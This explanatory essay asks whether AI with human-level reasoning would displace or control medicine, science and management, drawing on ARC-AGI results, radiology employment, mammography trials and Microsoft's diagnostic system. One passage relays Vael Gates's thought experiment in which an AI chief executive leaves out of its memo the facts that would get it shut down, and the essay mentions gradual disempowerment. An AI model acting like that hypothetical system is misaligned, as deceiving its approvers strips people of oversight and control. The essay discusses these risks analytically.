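# Would AI with human-level abstract reasoning take over medicine, science and management?

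## The question and the steps between ability and control

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now solve most of the puzzles researchers have built to measure abstract reasoning, the ability to find a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new problem. This ability differs from recalling facts and from physical work. Doctors, scientists and managers all depend on it. For example, a physician works out what links an odd set of symptoms, and a chemist guesses why one reaction worked after three had failed. A machine that reasoned as well as a person might therefore be able to take over these jobs, and machines doing them might end up running hospitals, laboratories, companies and public offices.

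That supposition mixes predictions about employment and power. A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan. A role is a whole job, including all its tasks, duties and legal responsibility. Displacement happens when machines take over a role, or most of its work, so that employers need fewer people in it. Control is the power to set an institution's aims and to overrule or remove whoever makes its decisions. A hospital could replace half its staff with software and keep full control of what it does, or keep all its staff and lose control if they came to sign whatever the software produced.

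### Predictions since 1965

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. He was badly wrong about the date, but he did not expect such machines to cause mass displacement. He thought people would keep working in roughly the same occupations because employers would use machines where machines had the greatest advantage over people, leaving plenty for people to do.

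In the same year, the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the later debate about control concerns that condition.

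In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them picked at random from those who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022), Gates asks whether and when anyone will build machines with abilities broad enough to be called "a CEO AI or a scientist AI". Gates had in mind a system able to replace all present-day jobs "whether or not we choose to have those jobs replaced", so the question was about ability and left displacement open. The interviewee, a computational neuroscientist, guessed "50 plus years", because rapid growth looks the same at the start whether or not it later levels off. This is one answer out of 97 and doesn't establish the opinion of the field.

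### How far the premise holds

The best-known tests of abstract reasoning are the ARC-AGI series, which the software engineer François Chollet began in 2019 and the non-profit ARC Prize now runs. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.) Each puzzle in the first two versions has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to colour the largest shape red, or to continue a line until it hits a wall and then turn it. The solver is also given one new grid and has to produce its partner exactly, a task in which general knowledge is of little use.

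People can solve these puzzles without training. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the second version, and at least two of them solved it, though no single person necessarily solved them all. The best AI models scored 3.0% in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 95.0% by September 2026, and its successor, GPT-6.2, reached 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

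ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to experiment to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is the number of actions a person needed, divided by the number the model needed, and then squared. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for the level. Using fewer actions than the person earns no bonus. A model that finished every level but used 26% more actions than the human reference would score about 63%, so a percentage on this test is not the share of games solved.

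At launch, the best model scored 0.37%, which ARC Prize's revised paper raised to 0.50% in April. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for the same model, using a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and handles its memory. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every setting for reasoning effort, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness. How the software handled memory evidently mattered more than how long the model reasoned.

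OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher figure and declared the test saturated. News outlets then compared 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, which had run on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison, which TNW had also made, and reported that on the same harness the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still an enormous jump for one generation of models.

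By late November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its Provider Adapter result, so GPT-6.2's score should be compared with that figure rather than with 62.7%. Other companies' models scored far lower. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, had 10.05%, and the newest listed model from China's DeepSeek had 5.81%, though differences in harness may account for part of the gap.

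On the narrow definition of abstract reasoning, the best models of three companies reach human level or come very close. Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median is a lower bar than the one The Decoder described at the launch, which was the second-best of ten first-time players. Results like these do not rule out that developers trained their models on similar games, which would make the games less novel than they look.

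The tests leave out most of what fills a working day. ARC Prize points out that its games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It does not claim that Astra is AGI. Players of ARC-AGI-3 don't have to calm a frightened patient, decide whether the goal was the right one, or pick anything up. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a November trial in which nine leading models controlled a simulated humanoid robot doing household and industrial chores. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 attempts, but none of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine.

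### Five steps

The path from a test score to control of an institution has five steps: ability on tests, reliability in real use, permission, adoption, and control itself. Progress can stall between any step and the next.

Reliability is how often a system gets the whole job right under real working conditions. Test scores predict it poorly, because whoever prepares a test has already set the goal, cleaned up the inputs and decided what counts as finished. On AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark that uses spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's own account in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The same model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. AA-AnalystAgent is more realistic, but it is still a test. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026)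 also relays complaints from users that the model stops during long tasks to ask them odd questions, or repeats the same steps in a loop, but these complaints are third-hand and deserve little weight by themselves.

Skill with a familiar set-up may not carry over to a new one. In tests by ARC Prize and researchers at Duke University, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a known game with the help of hand-made software and 0% on an unfamiliar game, The Decoder reported. But engineering around a model can also raise reliability quickly. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra directed robotic arms to stand three bottles upright and succeeded in 5 out of 10 attempts. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all 10. People who judge a model by its first clumsy deployment are therefore likely to underestimate what it can do.

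Permission is the legal and professional right to act, including licences, approvals and liability. A reliable system does not acquire it automatically. Medical licences belong to people who have qualified, and a board can revoke them. Regulators usually approve a device for one stated use, so good evidence on chest scans does not entitle it to read brain scans. A legislature, regulator or insurer must also decide who is liable for the system's errors, and can refuse or take years to do so even if the system makes fewer mistakes than people do.

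An organisation that has permission to use the system may still decline to. Adoption, meaning use in daily work, costs money, changes who does what, and often requires rebuilding records and routines that developed around people. In the bottle experiment, the AI processing cost $164.34 per attempt with the original controls and $12.72 with the improved ones, both more than most employers would pay to have three bottles stood upright. But falling prices can make adoption sudden, because a system that was far too expensive one year may be cheaper than a person soon afterwards.

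Whether adoption leads to loss of control depends on delegation, which means letting a system's output take effect without a person deciding each case. A bank that lets software approve small loans has delegated those decisions. It keeps control as long as it can change the lending rules, reverse a decision and switch the software off, and its staff know enough to tell when they should. Authority in name is the formal right to decide, while authority in fact belongs to whoever or whatever settles the outcome in practice. The same party usually holds both, so the difference goes unnoticed until that changes.

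In the interview of 24 March 2022, Gates gave the neuroscientist an example of how they might. An AI chief executive has the goal of making profit, and people must approve its larger plans based on a one-page memo that it writes. If some piece of information would lead them to shut it down, omitting that information serves the goal, even if no one programmed the AI to want to survive. The people would still formally approve the plans but would no longer control them. The neuroscientist replied that much depends on the objective people choose, and called profit a ridiculous choice, but had earlier doubted that a society, or even one company, could agree on a clear objective. The example is a thought experiment and shows only that a right of approval is weak protection when the approver depends on the machine for the facts.

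The steps can also happen out of order. People adopt chatbots for health advice without waiting for a regulator's permission. Delegation does not require human-level reasoning, since even a crude scoring formula has authority in practice if officials always follow it. People could therefore lose control without any machine seizing it. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that people lose influence over institutions bit by bit as AI replaces their labour and participation.

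### Speed and error

Two simple calculations explain why high ability can change a whole process less than one would expect. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 of those hours' work fifty times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 1.6. The other 20 hours stay as they were, so the project now takes 21.6 hours and runs about 4.6 times faster, nowhere near fifty. In general, if a share p of the work goes k times faster, the whole speeds up by

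1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer processors in 1967. With p at 80%, even an infinitely fast machine yields a speed-up of only 5, because the remaining 20%, the bottleneck, still takes as long as before. Raising p to 90% does far more than raising k, since the whole then runs about 8.5 times faster with k at 50. The possible gain therefore depends on what the slow part consists of. An organisation may be able to drop paperwork, but cleverness helps much less when the slow part is waiting to see whether patients recover.

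The formula gives speed, but how many workers AI displaces also depends on demand. In the example, people work 20 hours per project instead of 100. If customers want the same number of projects, four-fifths of the labour is no longer needed. If the lower price brings in five times as many projects, everyone stays employed, but in a different job.

Errors compound across steps. If a process has 50 steps and any single failure ruins the result, a 99% success rate at each step gives the whole process about a 60% chance of success (0.99^50). Raising the rate to 99.9% per step raises that chance to about 95%. This is one reason researchers also measure AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate.

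The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, so it overstates how often real work fails. A reviewer who catches and fixes nine errors in ten raises reliability per step from 99% to 99.9%. But the reviewer's hours add to the slow part of the first formula. If checking adds 10 hours to the 21.6, the speed-up falls from 4.6 to about 3.2. An organisation can recover some of that speed by checking less, which means delegating more, so the pressure to delegate grows as the machine gets faster.

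Running the model again is cheaper than paying a reviewer, but whether it exposes mistakes depends on whether they vary between attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of spreadsheet questions correctly on all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard and the errors random, the model would be right about 91% of the time on a single attempt, and comparing several attempts would expose most of the mistakes. If instead it always fails on the same questions in the same way, it is right 62.5% of the time on a single attempt, and all five attempts agree on each wrong answer. Only someone who can work out the answer independently will then catch the mistake.

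## Radiology since the prediction of 2016

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and other medical images. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would be better at the work within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but hasn't yet looked down. In July 2026, the year Hinton's longer deadline ran out, Quiroz-Gutierrez revisited the prediction in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

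Hinton predicted what AI would be able to do and assumed that radiologists would lose their jobs as a result. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He stands by that narrower claim, but he now expects radiologists to work with AI and get more done rather than be replaced by it.

### Jobs, pay and products

The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Eadicicco reports in *This job has become the ultimate case study* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a further 5% growth between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The Bureau's projection could turn out wrong if AI improves faster than its statisticians assumed.

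The number of radiologists responds slowly to a change in demand. A student who entered an American medical school in 2016 needed about nine years to qualify as a radiologist, so most of those now practising chose the field before Hinton made his prediction. Vacancies and pay respond faster. RadBoard, a recruitment platform, counted 7,469 active job postings for radiologists in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. A Medscape study put average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. RadBoard's figure is not an official count of unfilled posts, but employers would be unlikely to bid up pay if they expected to need fewer radiologists soon.

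A shortage of radiologic technologists, who take the images but do not interpret them, also often comes up in this debate. Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, write that the San Francisco Bay Area is about 600 technologists short. That figure is the gap between the region's 2,920 technologists and the number expected in a labour market of its size. They also suggest that AI may be closing off entry to such jobs by taking over the routine work on which beginners learn. They give no data for this, and both work on training programmes for people entering the field.

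By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices, of which 1,041 (77%) were for radiology, so hospitals have had many products to buy. Some of these devices may have few users. Radiologists told Eadicicco that they use AI to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and help summarise reports. They still make the diagnoses and write the reports themselves.

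### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on what happens when AI takes over some of the reading comes from a Swedish trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women attending breast screening to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in European screening programmes. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

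In the procedure that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist looked at these marks only after a first reading without them. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests. Transpara is an image-analysis system that its developers trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations. It does not do the kind of reasoning that the ARC puzzles test.

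The 2023 paper was an interim safety check. A single reader might miss cancers that a second would have caught, so the researchers had planned to consider stopping the trial if detection fell as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Detection was higher with AI than without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and Lång and colleagues claimed only that the procedure was safe. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) then analysed the whole trial population. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0021).

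Neither analysis could measure how many cancers the readers had missed. To find out, the researchers had to wait two years and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this final analysis, which covers the outcome the trial was designed to measure.

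| | Interim analysis (2023) | Full trial (2025 and 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 80,020 | 105,915 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.1 with AI, 5.1 without | 6.4 with AI, 5.0 without |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% in both groups | 1.5% with AI, 1.4% without |
| Screen readings by radiologists | 46,345 with AI, 83,231 without | 61,248 with AI, 109,692 without |
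| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | not yet known | 1.55 with AI, 1.76 without |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | not yet known | 80.5% with AI, 73.8% without |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore narrowly met the criterion, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

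The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, going by the published rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 or so may be cancers that AI caught one screening round early. Some might never have caused trouble, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. It is reassuring that Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. But none of the three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of AI and clinical reasoning.

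All the readings took place at one Swedish centre, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, one make of mammography machine and one AI system. A larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the gain in detection extends to other settings. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists used machines from five manufacturers and AI software different from the Swedish centre's. Detection was 17.6% higher with AI, and recalls did not increase. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

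### Why employment did not fall

Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures, so a 44% cut in readings doesn't necessarily threaten 44% of the jobs. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, thinks people who predicted the end of radiology confused reading scans with the whole job.

Figures on working time support his view. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports staffing data collected from all 16 breast centres in Norway, where two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In 2024 the centres had 70.7 radiologist positions. Reading about 247,000 examinations took only 6.5 of them, or 9%, and having AI do one of the two readings would save half of that. The 9% figure is probably too high, because Hovda and colleagues allowed a minute per reading,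 while the measured median was 25 seconds. Assessing a woman recalled after screening takes a radiologist about an hour.

Removing 4.5% of the work makes the whole job 1.05 times as fast, according to the speed-up formula. Removing both human readers would raise that only to 1.10. More recalls could easily cancel the gain. If AI raised the Norwegian recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 radiologist-years, more than the 3.3 saved on reading. In MASAI the recall rate rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%, which may have been due to chance.

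Screening mammograms are unusually quick to read, so the share is higher elsewhere. Radiologists in general are often said to spend about 36% of their time interpreting images. With p at 36%, the whole job would be 1.56 times faster if interpretation took no time and 1.22 times faster if it took half as long. Radiologists would be far from obsolete, but if the number of patients stayed the same, hospitals would need 36% fewer hours of their work in the first case and 18% fewer in the second. Radiologists' other tasks therefore limit how many jobs AI can displace, but they can't explain why employment rose.

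One possible reason for the rise is that AI made scans cheaper to read, so doctors ordered more of them. Jack Karsten, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Eadicicco that AI is increasing demand for radiologists' services. Demand has grown, but Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the growth in demand for health care to an ageing population and wider insurance coverage. Showing that AI was responsible would require evidence that the price of reading scans fell and that the number of scans then rose, and neither article offers any.

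In a screening programme, the price of reading images has little direct effect on demand, because health authorities decide which women to invite. Faster scanning is more likely to raise demand, because it produces more scans to read. René Vidal, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, says that AI can produce good MRI images from fewer measurements, which lets a hospital scan more patients in a day.

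A simpler explanation is that radiologists were already scarce. A hospital that can't fill its vacancies has no reason to dismiss anyone when software saves some hours, since other work is waiting. The medical news site AJMC quotes Gommers, the lead author of the final MASAI paper, as saying that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks and perhaps shorten waiting times. At a Norwegian breast centre, a 5% rise in workload would use up everything saved on reading. Scarcity would protect radiologists much less if AI took over a large part of the job, because the backlog would eventually run out.

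Liability is another possible reason that AI has not replaced radiologists. Patients can sue a radiologist who misses a tumour, but it is unclear how anyone could hold an AI system responsible for the same mistake. Lång and colleagues cited the legal uncertainty around AI as a stand-alone reader as one reason to leave recall decisions to radiologists. Liability explains why hospitals want a doctor's name on each report better than it explains how many doctors they employ. One radiologist could sign twice as many reports if the software did most of the work, provided that the radiologist, hospital and insurer all accepted the risk.

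The rules on what AI is permitted to do have a more direct effect. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for reading a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let AI read alone would lose that income, however accurate the AI was. Hovda and colleagues think current European guidelines and the EU's AI Act allow AI to replace at most one of the two readers of a mammogram. They add that legislators have yet to define what human oversight means in practice, which could allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone.

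*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy's guideline panel now suggests using AI to decide whether a mammogram gets one reading or two, as in MASAI. But American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so any large saving there would have to come from removing that reader, which the payment rule discourages.

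### Reading without a radiologist

If rules are holding back a technology that already works, the displacement of radiologists may only be delayed. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that regulation is what prevents AI from replacing them.

Some of the screening evidence supports the 2016 prediction. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did, a difference within the margin the researchers had set. Radiologists still met to discuss the suspicious cases before recalling anyone, so the AI replaced only their first look at each mammogram.

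Eisemann and colleagues, whose affiliations include the company that makes the software in the German study, calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 56.7% of all mammograms that the software tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, close to the 17.6% achieved when radiologists read everything, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists' reading of the mammograms tagged as normal led to 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers.

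The interim results of MASAI show a similar pattern. About three-quarters of the women in the AI group (30,464) had scores from 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. That is one cancer for about every 5,000 mammograms, or 100 hours of reading at the rate of 50 an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably ask whether they would save more lives by spending those hours on other work. Women whose cancers were missed because no radiologist read their mammograms might disagree, and might sue.

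Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, argues against removing the expert because he thinks much of an algorithm's performance comes from an expert reviewing its output. The German calculation is evidence against this for the mammograms that look most clearly normal, but it counts only cancers found at screening, so it leaves out any that the software and the radiologists both missed.

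The radiologists may have missed some of the same cancers as the software, because they could see its tag. Where they could see it, they found about 13 cancers per 100,000 mammograms tagged as normal. In the control group, where the tag was hidden, they found about 23. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists tended to choose the AI viewer for scans that looked normal, so the tag may not have caused the difference. Still, the difference is consistent with radiologists relaxing when the software had found nothing. Sánchez also reviews experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. If radiologists rely on the software in this way, they no longer provide an independent check, and comparing AI alone with AI plus radiologist will make them look less useful than they would be if they read the scans independently.

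In MASAI, at least, the radiologists kept real authority. Their instructions were to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the interim analysis, the software had flagged 490 such women. The radiologists recalled only 189 of them, 136 of whom had cancer, and overruled the software on the other 301. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on AI could grow if studies keep finding it safe.

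Regulators have already let AI do a few narrow tasks without a specialist. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease. No specialist checked its results at the point of care, and it met the targets the FDA had agreed to in advance. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which issues final reports on chest X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence. Neither system does a radiologist's whole job, but many scans are easy and normal, and permission to report them without a doctor could spread from one type of scan to the next.

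How far this would go depends on what kind of AI hospitals can buy. An economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks most jobs are reasonably safe as long as AI doesn't become something like AGI. The systems in the Swedish and German studies were far from AGI. They scored images and marked suspicious spots, but they could not discuss a case with a surgeon or work out which scan to order next. A system that reasoned as well as a radiologist might do both, which would raise the share of the job open to automation well above 36%. Radiologists' steady employment during ten years of narrow image-reading software is therefore weak evidence about what hospitals would do with such a system.

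## AI systems that diagnose patients

The software in the mammography trials scored images, and doctors handled the rest of the case. Diagnosing a patient from the start takes more reasoning, because the doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and which disease would explain all the results. Sánchez cites estimates that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million adult outpatients a year in the United States, and that about 795,000 people a year die or are permanently disabled because of them.

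Computer scientists have worked on diagnosis since the 1950s. INTERNIST-I, a program from the 1970s, could make complex diagnoses in internal medicine, and the later DXplain and Isabel did about as well as a consensus of experts. Yet these programs had little effect on patient care, as Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues note in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). Current systems are built on large language models, which can question a patient in ordinary language and follow up on the answers.

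### How Microsoft tests a diagnosing machine

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published Microsoft's results for its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, while generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases it scored 80.3%, compared with 46.8% for the physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

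*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint from Microsoft, describes the test. Its 304 cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them to teach doctors. Earlier tests based on these cases usually gave the model a full summary and asked for a list of likely diseases. In Microsoft's version, the person or AI being tested starts with only two or three sentences, and can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a single final diagnosis. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and has not improved on antibiotics.

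A language model called the gatekeeper has the whole case file and releases a finding only when the player requests it. It rejects vague requests, so a player has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work", and it does not interpret results. Once the player gives a final diagnosis, another language model, the judge, compares it with the published one and awards one to five points. A score of four or more counts as correct, meaning that any remaining error would hardly have changed the patient's treatment. The researchers also estimate the cost of the investigation, using an American health system's price list for the tests and $300 for each visit to a doctor.

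MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks the tests that would best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and the fifth checks that the panel is consistent. They debate until they agree on the next step.

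One case shows how the panel can help. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, o3 considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test, at a total cost of $795.

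### How much the panel adds

Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying language model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 scored 78.9% with only a short, basic prompt. The panel added about four points and cut the estimated cost per case from $8,400 to about $5,400. Inc. Russia also gives figures for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

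| Underlying model | Correct on the difficult cases, alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025 preprint) | 78.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 when neither used the panel and better when both did. The software around a model can change its apparent ability more than a new model generation does, as with the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. But on the emergency cases, the panel made no significant difference to GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it.

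Microsoft also says that MAI-DxO chose tests costing between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests, but this does not hold at every setting. In the 2025 preprint, the physicians spent an average of $2,963 per case. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO, which ran several panels and combined their answers, got 85.5% of cases right at an average cost of $7,184. A cheaper version got 79.9% right at $2,396. Nearly all the money goes on tests, which someone still has to carry out. Running the language model cost only about 15 cents a case, so cheaper AI would barely reduce the bill.

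### Who the doctors were

The 47-point gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians on the difficult cases depends heavily on which physicians were tested. For the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They barred them from using search engines and other online medical sources, because the published answers were online. The doctors got 19.9% of cases right, and the best of them got 41%. In the *Science* paper, the physicians could consult reference material and scored 36.1%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the ban nearly halved the doctors' score.

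Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı* explains that the physicians in the *Science* comparison attempted only the 56 most recent of the 304 cases, a subset the developers had set aside. The difference probably doesn't favour the AI, since the systems in the preprint tended to do slightly better on those 56 than on the full set. Using recent cases also helped to rule out memorisation, because the *Journal* had published most of them after the 2025 models finished training. That check is weaker for newer models, which may have seen some of the cases in training.

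No specialists took part in either version. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist rather than trying to identify it alone. The doctors in the preprint spent about 12 minutes on each case, while several specialists had often worked on the published diagnosis. Nori and colleagues ask whether such an AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The AI could do clearly better than a team, worse, or anything in between. But many patients can't see a team quickly, and for them the relevant comparison is with a lone generalist.

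### What a simulated patient leaves out

Simulated patients answer every question clearly and in clinical language, while real patients forget things, play down their drinking, and mention the important symptom as they leave. The test also uses published cases, and most of a family doctor's patients do not have a disease unusual enough to publish. Because none of the cases involve healthy people or people with harmless complaints, the test cannot show how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one.

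The gatekeeper makes up some of the findings. Players often asked for tests that the real patient never had. In a pilot, the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, and players could infer that they were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result without saying so. Because the gatekeeper has access to the correct diagnosis, an invented result might hint at the answer. A panel of physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies for such hints, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and concluded that none had given the diagnosis away.

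The preprint used o3 to judge the diagnoses. The best-scoring panel was also played by o3, so the grading could have favoured its own answers. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on only five. In four of those, they thought the original grade was too strict.

The emergency cases have a different weakness, which is their answer key. The reference diagnoses come from hospital records, and clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the diagnosis in 13 (18%), according to Libnanews. The reviewed records may not be typical, but if the others had errors at the same rate, a perfect doctor would disagree with the answer key on almost one unreviewed case in five. Scores of 80% to 85% would then be close to the highest the test can register, which might explain why the panel brought no improvement there. The physicians' 46.8% is also harder to interpret, because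 some of the answers marked wrong may have been right.

These patients were not typical of an emergency department either. All of them were admitted to hospital with a complaint the researchers could identify, and none went straight to intensive care.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the result a step towards "medical superintelligence". In an upcoming study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, consenting patients will get their usual care and also talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

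### Real records and patient actors

Researchers at the same Boston hospital and Harvard Medical School tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 76 real emergency cases, in a study that *Science* published in April 2026. They graded its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. That is a difference of about nine of the 76 patients.

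The researchers used the records unedited, so the model worked from whatever hurried staff had typed. Adam Rodman, a senior author, had expected it to do badly. But nurses and doctors had already questioned and examined these patients, and the model had their notes. The team did not conclude that AI was ready to practise alone or that hospitals could take physicians out of diagnosis, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

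Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) gathers information from the patient in a written conversation and then suggests diagnoses. One of the papers behind it, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, argues that earlier AI for reading scans, eye photographs and skin images lacked this ability. (A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms.) In simulated consultations, AMIE did as well as primary care doctors and in some respects better, though the patients were trained actors who followed scripts and were not ill themselves.

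### AMIE in a Boston clinic

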